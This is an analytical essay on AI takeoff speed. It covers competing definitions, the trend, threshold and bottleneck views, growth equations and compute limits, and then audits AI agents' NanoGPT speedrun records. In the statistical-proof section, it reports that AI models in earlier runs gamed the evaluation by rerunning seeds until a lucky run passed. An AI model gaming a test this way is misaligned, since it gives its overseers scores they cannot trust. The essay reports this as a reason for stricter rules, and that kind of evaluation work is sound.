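# Reading early automated research results as evidence about takeoff speed

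## What takeoff speed means and which results are at issue

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from contributing modestly to research and the economy to far exceeding humans at both. AI Impacts, a project that gathers research on the future of AI, describes it more loosely as AI's change from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is how long this change takes. It differs from *timelines*, which forecasters use to mean when a given milestone will arrive. Two people can both expect AI to automate scientific work in 2028 and still disagree about how much the world will have changed by 2030.

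Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI forecasting, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that takeoff speed underlies a huge range of disagreements about AI risk and policy. If a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leading country can probably impose its will on the rest. If the change takes longer, governments have some time to adapt to one round of new technology before the next arrives.

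For years, the debate about takeoff speed relied on historical analogies, economic models and intuition. Now there is also evidence from AI agents, which are language models that run code and work through many steps without a person involved in each one. These agents have begun to improve the training of AI models by setting records in public training contests, writing faster code for AI chips, and tuning small models overnight. Most takeoff scenarios depend on this kind of work, so the results are relevant to takeoff speed, but they may not measure it directly.

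### The research feedback loop

In each scenario, AI systems do research on AI, the research yields more capable systems, and those systems do the next round of research better or faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers systems that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Some researchers expect such systems to cause an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that ends in AI far beyond human ability. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the ability of researchers, human or artificial, to find them. Each round would then take longer than the last.

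How much difference could the loop make? Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an economic model to find out. Its central quantity is effective compute, which combines the amount of computation that goes into training a model with the quality of the algorithms:

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. In his model, crossing that gap takes roughly 12 years with human investment alone, and about five if AI systems take over part of the research as they improve. The size of the gap is very uncertain, and he thought any factor from ten to a hundred million was plausible, so the comparison between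 12 and five years is more useful than either number.

The loop is already partly closed at the leading companies. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but people were still much better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust. Anthropic thought a system able to design its own successor could come soon but was not inevitable.

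### Measuring how long takeoff lasts

The oldest definition in common use comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff speed by the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. According to AI Impacts, he called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Neither the start nor the end of this interval is easy to identify, and few people now use "slow" to mean decades or centuries.

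In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that avoids the terms "human-level" and "superintelligence". Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. Statisticians could determine afterwards from ordinary economic data whether takeoff had been slow. But the test could miss explosive growth in AI capabilities if bottlenecks elsewhere delayed or prevented its effect on output, which is why Davidson prefers another measure.

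Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they gave it priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. He admits that the starting point is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as automated driving could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% the world might already have changed beyond recognition. In his simulations, the median takeoff lasted about three years, with a tenth lasting under ten months and another tenth over twelve years.

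Other forecasters time the interval between milestones in AI research itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses three main ones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, and so makes all the human researchers obsolete.
- Artificial superintelligence exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

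Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, estimated a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance of getting there in under three years. These are his adjusted judgements; the model with his settings gave 26% and 43%.

Writing on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra instead defines stages of AI research by what would happen if the people or the AI systems were removed. Research reaches *adequacy* when AI systems alone could keep it moving at any pace above zero. It reaches *parity* when losing the AI systems would hurt it more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when the people only hinder it. She thought adequacy was very close, guessed that parity would follow a couple of years later, and expected supremacy within another year. Adequacy may go unnoticed in practice, since no company would hand its research to systems that could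 barely keep it moving.

A slow takeoff now generally means one that lasts many years, and a fast one means months to a year or two. Davidson's median of three years falls between the two. The same future could also be called fast or slow depending on how takeoff is measured. In Davidson's simulations, the median time from 20% to 100% automation is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy but 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, because research starts to automate earlier. A forecast of "fast takeoff" is hard to check unless it specifies a start and finish.

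### Duration and warning

People often use "slow" to mean that progress is smooth, with each system only somewhat better than the one before, rather than that it takes a long time. Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it but the slope is still dangerously steep. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* argues that the "slow" scenario may well reach powerful AI sooner than the "fast" one, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" to describe the shape of the curve.

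A calculation adapted from *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how misleading the word "slow" can be. Suppose AI can do anything people can, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose also that human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
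| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output first doubles within a single year between years 4 and 5. It had very nearly doubled over the previous four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete that doubling, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. Yet AI's share of the economy rises from less than 4% in year 1 to three quarters in year 5, and AI output grows smoothly throughout. Someone watching only total output would have had perhaps two years of clear warning.

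Whether takeoff is visible beforehand depends partly on where one looks. On the classic fast view, as Cotra sketches it on Planned Obsolescence, batteries, materials and spacecraft improve at about their usual pace while AI systems rapidly improve one another, and then centuries' worth of physical technology arrives within months or even days. The AI systems' own abilities might rise steeply but continuously over the same years. On the slower view, the self-improvement loop needs automated factories and chip plants as well as automated researchers, and physical signs of takeoff appear before science is fully automated. On either view, results from AI research might give early warning. How much warning partial automation gives is disputed, and smooth progress so far does not rule out a short takeoff.

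### Speedruns, kernels and autoresearch

Three kinds of result come up repeatedly in this discussion. All of them come from tasks with an automatic score, which is a large part of why AI agents can work on these tasks for days without supervision.

A *speedrun* is a public contest to train a fixed kind of model to a fixed quality in the least time or the fewest training steps. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, which *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* describes as a competition to train a GPT-2 model, a small language model of 2019 design, in the shortest time. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, contestants on the main track must bring the model's validation loss down to 3.28 on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The company Prime Intellect has run agents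 on a variant that counts training steps, so they can improve the score only by making the model learn more per step, not by speeding up the code.

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a GPU, the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models. A new kernel is scored by how much faster it runs than an earlier version, provided its output is still correct. Kernel speed matters because training repeats the same few operations an enormous number of times.

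In an *autoresearch* loop, an agent tunes a small model by trial and error and is scored on the model's quality after a training run of fixed length. The name comes from Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), which applies the loop to nanochat, his compact program for training a chat model. The agent may edit only one file, which contains the model's design and training procedure. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. That allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night. A person writes the agent's instructions but does not otherwise intervene.

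The score is validation bits per byte, which is the model's total prediction error on unseen text, in bits, divided by the length of the text in bytes. Dividing by bytes lets the agent change how the model cuts text into pieces without distorting the comparison. Most experiments fail. When the system in *AutoScientists* (2026) put teams of agents on the nanochat task, it kept about 11% of what it tried. Of the seven improvements it kept, some fitted more training steps into the five minutes, some enlarged the model, and some made each step more effective.

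### What a result can say about takeoff

An observation is evidence for one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first than under the second. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A forecaster states their starting view as odds and multiplies those odds by the ratio to get the updated odds.

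In an invented example, a forecaster considers only fast and slow takeoff and gives fast a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. An AI agent then sets a speedrun record. She thinks this had a 90% chance of happening by now if takeoff will be fast, and a 60% chance if it will be slow. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 3 and her probability of fast takeoff rises to 33%. If no agent had set a record by now, the ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and her probability would have dropped to about 8%. She should consider both outcomes before looking. If she raises her estimate after every record but never lowers it in months without one, she has made a mistake.

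| Observation | Probability if fast | Probability if slow | Likelihood ratio | Chance of fast, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record most people expected | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| A startling feat, unlikely either way | 3% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Something rare unless takeoff is fast | 30% | 3% | 10 | 77% |

A startling result can be weaker evidence about takeoff speed than an expected one. Surprise shows that a result was improbable overall, but gives little indication of which hypothesis made it more likely. This is the central difficulty with early automated research results, because a very impressive one can be about equally likely under slow and fast takeoff.

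Anthropic, for example, tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, while the program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. This is a large improvement for one year, but AI would also become very good at optimising code against a fixed target on the way to a slow takeoff, and it may stay at that stage for a long time if choosing the targets proves hard to automate.

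The same problem arises on a smaller scale when METR asks whether AI agents have shallower ideas than people do. As of April 2026, AI agents shared credit for four records in the NanoGPT speedrun, and none contained an idea that would count as deep under METR's classification. A random handful of recent human records would have looked much the same, so these four are almost no evidence either way.

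Even so, likelihood ratios for takeoff speed need not be exactly 1. In Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be shorter when advanced AI is easier to build, partly because the gap between merely useful AI and AI that can do everything is then smaller. A result suggesting that such AI will arrive sooner is therefore also some evidence for a fast takeoff. That evidence is only as strong as the correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff, and a forecaster who treats the two as the same will update too far toward a fast takeoff.

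## How the trend view and the threshold view differ in what they predict

The two main views differ on what happens while AI can do some AI research but not all of it. On the *trend view*, AI's effect on research grows continuously, so forecasters can estimate takeoff speed by measuring how fast it grows. On the *threshold view*, partial automation has little effect on the overall pace of research until AI reaches a certain capability, and then progress jumps. On a third view, the *bottleneck view*, shortages of computing power, data or human cooperation keep progress slow even after AI can do all the research.

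Both views allow for *narrow wins*, but they differ in what they predict will come afterward. A narrow win, such as a speedrun record or a faster kernel, is an improvement that AI produces on one well-defined, automatically scored research problem.

### The argument for continuity

Christiano made the best-known case for continuity in 2018, in the essay that introduced his four-year doubling test. He argued that almost anything worth building has a slightly worse version that is easier to build. If many groups want the thing, one of them will build and use the worse version first. AI that transforms research over a few years should therefore come before AI that transforms it in a month, and AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is excellent at it. He also expected people to be contributing only modestly to research by the time they stopped doing it altogether, so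 their departure would not cause a sudden burst of progress.

In September 2021 Christiano debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading advocate of the threshold view. Christiano described a continuous path that still ends very fast, in which AI first doubles the speed of the whole field, then perhaps doubles it again six months later, and again three months after that. Anyone measuring the field's speed would see the first doubling before the later ones.

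In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of his model, Davidson gives takeoff about a 15% chance of lasting under a year and a 60% chance of lasting under five, even with no break in the curve. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. His 10,000-fold gap would take almost six years to cross at fivefold growth and two years at a hundredfold. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of the model's inputs, predicts that takeoff will probably be slow from today's AI to AI that matches people, then probably fast from there to superintelligence.

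Davidson also responds to the worry that the last few tasks will hold up progress. He thinks AI that could do 90% of cognitive tasks would speed up AI research and attract so much investment that AI could soon do the remaining 10%. This challenges the threshold view, which holds that 90% automation might not change much.

### The argument for a threshold

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the subject with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Each time the team pulled a control rod out another six inches, the neutron level rose and then plateaued. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing, which it did, because k had passed 1. Someone who knew only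 the earlier readings would have expected another plateau.

Yudkowsky uses this comparison to ask how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces, and says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. If the ratio is less than one to one, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly more, growth speeds up gradually across the whole economy. If it is far more, a single system may get far ahead of everything else.

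He expects large returns, partly because of human evolution. The human cortex has roughly four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet people achieve far more than four times as much. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans also didn't take ten times as long as the step before it, so improvements in intelligence apparently did not become exponentially harder to find. People have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains, whereas AI could use each improvement to search for the next.

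He also distrusts trend lines. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, reflects how fast human engineers solved a series of problems. Faster engineers should push the curve above its old path. Similarly, a slope that forecasters measured while people did most of the research may not hold once AI does it.

In response to the evolutionary argument, Christiano argues that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to build technology, whereas AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replies that the leap from chimpanzees to humans still shows that a small change in design can produce very general ability. They also disagree about where such changes come from. Christiano expects big jumps mainly in areas where few people have invested, while Yudkowsky expects decisive inventions to come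 from outside the approaches most people in a field are pursuing, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. AI companies now spend heavily on automating their own research, which favours Christiano's assumption about investment but doesn't settle whether the crucial idea lies where they are looking.

Yudkowsky's remark about compilers applies most directly to narrow wins. An optimising compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code, can compile its own source code and become faster, but repeating this does not set off an intelligence explosion. AI might be in a similar position until it can do computer science about as well as people can, and people would have to drive most of the progress until then. His median guess in 2013 was that an explosion needs much more than a better compiler but significantly less than many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. An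 agent that writes faster kernels has the same limitation as the compiler unless it can keep finding new kinds of improvement.

However, passing a threshold need not produce a sudden jump. In Fermi's reactor, k was 1.0006, and the neutron level took two minutes to double because a small share of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a similar delay, between research and deployment, in a formal model of AI progress. Training and testing a new AI system can take months. In the paper's model, self-amplifying progress begins at a boundary where the gains from better AI outweigh the growing difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. If returns are only slightly above that boundary, progress would accelerate gently,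 much as the trend view predicts. An abrupt takeoff would require returns well above the boundary or a much shorter delay.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same feedback with an equation. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given level of AI ability, and let R be the amount of research going on. Then, leaving out a constant:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

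*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses this law of motion and explains its two exponents. λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the research multiplies the growth rate by about 1.5. β (beta) captures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 24% unless research increases. A fixed human staff would therefore make slower and slower progress.

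Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and substituting A for R gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio is the *returns to research*: the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, so doubling the input yields one and a half doublings of efficiency. That is more than enough to supply the next doubling of input, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer.

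A more general version covers partial automation. If a 1% rise in software efficiency raises total research input by ε%, the exponent in the last equation becomes λε − β, and growth accelerates only if r × ε is greater than 1. Full automation with no other limits gives ε = 1. If research also depends on something that does not grow with software, ε is lower, so r must be higher for growth to accelerate.

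### Bottlenecks after full automation

Experiments are the most discussed example. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software progress does not produce more chips. Suppose research input is (AI labour)^(2/3) × (experiment compute)^(1/3), and experiment compute stays fixed. Doubling AI labour then raises research input by only 59%. Here ε is 2/3, so r must exceed 1.5 rather than 1.

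That formula is fairly generous, because extra labour can always partly make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general one, with an *elasticity of substitution* that determines how easily labour can replace research compute. When the elasticity is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and a shortage of either eventually limits research. For example, if the elasticity is 0.5, the inputs have equal weights, and one unit of each produces one unit of research, then even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the research with compute fixed. Progress might speed up for a while, but it would slow down again however large r was.

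Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list other inputs that could run short. People may remain necessary if AI lacks "taste", the judgement about which ideas deserve attention. The chips that run AI researchers, training compute or high-quality data may also be scarce. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues find that diminishing returns or bottlenecks could prevent one even with such machines.

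Yudkowsky disputes a more basic pessimistic argument, that most search problems grow exponentially, so ever larger investments of thought bring only small gains. Chess appears to support this argument, because multiplying a fixed program's computing power adds only a steady number of rating points. But better programs have achieved higher ratings with less computation. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computation. Diminishing returns to hardware therefore do not establish that returns to better software are equally poor.

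Researchers might also find ways around a shortage of experiment compute. *What if automating AI R&amp;D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions better extrapolation from small experiments, software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, and progress that needs no experiments at all. If the compute needed per experiment fell as fast as software improved, the number of experiments would grow along with the AI workforce, and ε could return to 1. So the dispute is partly about whether research is limited by the number of chips or by the number of useful experiments those chips can run. Even an explosive phase would probably end. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that runaway growth usually meets frictions and flattens into an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows where those frictions would begin for automated AI research.

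Davidson's three-year median concerns what AI could do, leaving aside obstacles to its use in the wider economy. He guesses that AI's actual use will take about ten years to rise from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, provided that people keep AI under control, though he expects use to follow ability fairly closely within AI research. Yudkowsky also thinks that regulation and bureaucracy limit AI's economic effects, but contrary to the usual conclusion, he infers that world output could stay near its trend until an abrupt end.

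### How large is r?

To estimate r, researchers compare the past growth of software efficiency with the past growth of research input. Efficiency growth is easier to observe. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about nine and a half doublings. r is about 1 if research input also doubled nine and a half times, and about 1.9 if it doubled only five times. Cunningham and colleagues count efficiency growth inside AI companies and spending on each kind of research input among the biggest unknowns.

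*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Erdil and co-authors as the most detailed one then available on returns to software research. Erdil and co-authors concluded that returns may be high enough for runaway growth in software, but that the evidence was not conclusive. Eth and Davidson's 2025 study for Forethought asked what r would imply once AI had fully automated AI research. Tadepalli instead asks how fast automation itself must advance, and this leads him to two kinds of returns:

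- Efficiency returns concern how much work AI can do per unit of compute, on research tasks it can already perform. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.
- Capability returns concern how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks and so loosens the limit that human labour sets. His central estimate is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

Both must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI researchers are of little use if people still have to do a crucial part of the work, however many AI researchers there are, or if there are too few copies of an AI that can do everything. Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them, and the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than any other input. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85%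 of those with the fastest fifth.

That 49% is not a probability of fast takeoff. Tadepalli's model omits shortages of training and experiment compute, which would make an explosion less likely. An acceleration with returns just above 1 might also take many years.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives reasons to doubt all estimates of this kind. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but relatively small ones when it uses little. The estimates of r would then be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates also cover only the efficiency of training models. The size of an AI workforce depends on the efficiency of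 running them, where returns could be higher or lower. A reasonable range for r still includes values above and below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate more directly how much AI progress speeds up AI research. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score, and ask how much each extra point raises research productivity. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each point adds at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%. The feedback is therefore still too weak to sustain an acceleration without more people or chips, though it has been getting stronger. The 9% depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so the distance to the threshold is quite uncertain.

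### Three hypotheses that agree this year

The arguments reduce to three hypotheses about the pace of software progress:

- *Steady*: AI helps more each year, but diminishing returns offset the help, so the overall pace hardly changes.
- *Compounding*: each improvement speeds up the next, and the pace rises visibly and continuously.
- *Threshold*: the pace changes little until AI gains some missing ability, and then it jumps.

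The trend view is compatible with either of the first two hypotheses, since the measured slope is a fair guide to the future under both. The bottleneck view predicts something like the steady hypothesis even after full automation.

An invented example shows how all three cases can start from the same evidence. Suppose that in each case agents set the same four speedrun records this year and software efficiency doubles. Throughout, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5, and the pace updates once a year. In the steady case, fixed experiment compute holds ε at 2/3, so AI's growing help exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. In the compounding case, experiments need less compute as software improves, and ε is 1. The threshold case matches the steady one until the start of year 5, when AI learns to choose experiments as well as the best people do and research input rises twentyfold.

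| Year | Steady: doublings that year | Compounding: doublings that year | Threshold: doublings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Total gain in efficiency | 32-fold | about 140-fold | about 1,050-fold |

In year 1 the records do not support any hypothesis over the others. By year 2 the pace under the compounding hypothesis is about 15% higher than under the others, which noisy data could easily hide, but by year 4 the difference should be clear. The steady and threshold hypotheses predict the same pace for four years, so measuring the overall pace could not distinguish them in that time. A forecaster would have to look at which missing input is holding research back and whether AI is getting close to supplying it.

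The value of r does not settle the matter either, since it is the same in all three columns. They differ in how research input responds to better software. Real results so far resemble those in year 1. METR found in 2026 that the best agents could make significant improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun on their own, but that these were small compared with the total human effort on it. Someone who held any of the three hypotheses could have expected that result.

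### What would count against each view

Critics of the threshold view complain that it is consistent with whatever has happened so far. In 2021 Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for near-term predictions and got few. Yudkowsky replied that his confident claims were about later stages, and that in hindsight people can always find some curve that stayed smooth. If smooth progress is equally likely on both views, it is not evidence against the threshold view. By the same standard, a sudden leap is evidence for the threshold view only if that view made leaps more likely in advance than the trend view did.

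Evidence could refute at least one claim of the threshold view, that partial automation adds little to the overall pace. This would be wrong if AI doubled the speed of the whole field while people still chose the problems and judged the results. Yudkowsky also accepted that economic growth of 10% a year, clearly due to widespread use of AI, would look like the start of Christiano's scenario. Years without an explosion are weaker evidence against the threshold view. In 2013 Yudkowsky reasoned that because AI had kept reaching new combinations of intelligence and search without an explosion, the next combination was much less than 50% likely to cause one. He still gave a much higher chance that some later combination would.

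Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a near-term question on which they differed. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a likelihood ratio of at least 4, but it is much weaker evidence for a threshold in AI research, because the question tested only how fast AI would improve at one kind of mathematics. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive economic effect.

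The trend view is most likely to go wrong in choosing which trend to follow, because usefulness can jump while a benchmark score rises smoothly. If a research project has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never finishes. At 99% it finishes 37% of projects, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. That last improvement adds less than one percentage point to the agent's score on a test of single steps. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt but doesn't remove the problem.

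Replacing staff with AI can have a similar effect. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a late surge in economic output, and the same could happen inside a laboratory. AI that is slightly worse than the staff at choosing experiments may change few decisions, while a slightly better version could take over most of them. Christiano would answer that companies will find uses for the weaker version and improve it step by step, so some measure of usefulness should rise before AI takes over most of the decisions.

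A benchmark can also overstate acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad abilities that matter across the economy, and the narrow ones could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. AI might even become extremely good at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but remain poor at others, and the weaker kinds would limit the whole loop. Steep improvement in speedrun records would then look like compounding even though the overall pace was steady.

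## Checking a speedrun record

A forecaster needs to know how a speedrun record was achieved before giving it any weight. The NanoGPT speedrun is easier to audit than most automated research because every record comes with its code and a description of what changed.

The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. METR counted 77 records from 36 contributors by March 2026, with a best time of 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The record later fell to 39.9 seconds. The latest record on the main track is 6.7 seconds, which Brunborg (2026) announced on 28 October 2026 in *N-gram hinted language modeling*. On the optimizer track, which counts training steps instead of seconds, the latest claim in August 2026 was 2,600 steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, it was a human record in a submission the organisers had not yet merged.

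### Rules, hardware and starting point

Main-track contestants may redesign the model, rewrite its kernels or change how it learns, so a record there can come from faster code, better learning or both. On the optimizer track, contestants may change only the optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights based on its errors, and related settings such as the learning rate. A winning method may even make each step slower. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, called this track closer to research because the aim is to find the best method, not the fastest program.

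Brunborg's record shows how much can depend on what the rules leave open. A machine with eight GPUs also has ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This cut the time by 83%, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 put together. The gain is real under the rules, but part of the model's accuracy now comes from looking text up, so the record doesn't show that GPUs can train a model six times as fast.

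Small changes to the measuring conditions also affect record times. In Brunborg's list of records, one entry went from 176 to 179.8 seconds under a new timing, with no change to the method. An upgrade to PyTorch, the software library the contest code runs on, later cut the record from 178 to 173.8 seconds. Both shifts are a little over 2%, larger than most of the gains AI agents have made.

An agent that starts from the latest record has to find something new to improve on it, but one that starts from an old baseline can make a large gain by rediscovering known methods. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes runs with both kinds of gain. The company had two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, work on the optimizer track for two weeks. The initial target was 3,500 steps, and Claude got down to 3,100 in its first long run.

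Meanwhile, human contributors reached 2,990 steps and overtook the agents. Shortly before publishing, Prime Intellect restarted the agents with the newest human records. Claude then reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950. Claude's result therefore beat the human record by 60 steps, although a chart of the agents' progress from the original target would show a drop of 570.

### The size of the gain

Percentage gains are better than seconds for comparing records, because a one-second gain is trivial at 45 minutes but large at 7 seconds. The table gives percentage gains for the four records that the official history credited jointly to an AI agent and a person as of April 2026, and for two later results.

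| AI system | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge, record 32 | 159.4 s | 157.5 s | 1.2% |
| Locus, record 60 | 106.9 s | 105.9 s | 0.9% |
| Aster, record 69 | 92.1 s | 91.7 s | 0.5% |
| Station, record 72 | 91.0 s | 89.8 s | 1.3% |
| Prime Intellect's agents, May 2026 | 2,990 steps | 2,930 steps | 2.0% |
| Recursive's system, June 2026 | 79.7 s | 77.5 s | 2.8% |

The four jointly credited records together cut the time by about 3.8%, while the total reduction from record 32 to record 72 was 44%. Agents thus shared credit for about a tenth of the 41 records in that stretch and about 7% of the progress, measured in doublings of speed. They made a real contribution, but the contest would have gone much the same without it.

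The largest gain in the table comes from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). The company's system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, and checks the result for cheating and noise before choosing the next experiment. It reached 77.5 seconds, which beat the record at the time. However, Brunborg's list has no entry at 77.5 seconds and goes from 79.7 to 79.2 to 76.3. A forecaster can count the result as a demonstration that an automated system could beat the best public time, but should not also count it as one of the contest's records.

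Small gains are normal in this contest for both people and agents. Most entries in 2025 and early 2026 saved less than 2%, but the exceptions are very large. The record just before Brunborg's combined half a dozen changes and cut the time by 41%. One exceptional idea can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones, so the average of the agents' few results so far could be a poor guide to what they will contribute.

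### Statistical proof

Training the same recipe twice gives slightly different losses, because each run depends on a *random seed*, a number that sets such things as the model's starting weights. An agent with enough computing power could rerun a recipe that narrowly fails until a lucky run passes. In its August 2026 comparison of models on the optimizer track, Prime Intellect prevented this by training each candidate recipe eight times, on seeds the agents could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so a recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand attempts.

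We can estimate from that margin how noisy single runs are. A one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to about 3.1 standard errors, so the standard error of the eight-run average is about 0.00141 / 3.1 = 0.00045. Averaging eight runs reduces noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

A recipe with a true average loss of 3.281 should fail, but a single run would still come in under 3.28 about 22% of the time. An agent that tried ten seeds would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The same recipe would almost never pass under the eight-run rule. Prime Intellect tightened its rules after models in earlier runs abused the number of samples to pass the test.

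A stricter test also changes the score. The leaderboard had accepted one well-tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but the same recipe needed 3,290 steps to pass Prime Intellect's test. That 40-step difference is two thirds of the agents' lead in May, so two results are comparable only if both were held to the same standard of proof.

### The human share and the compute

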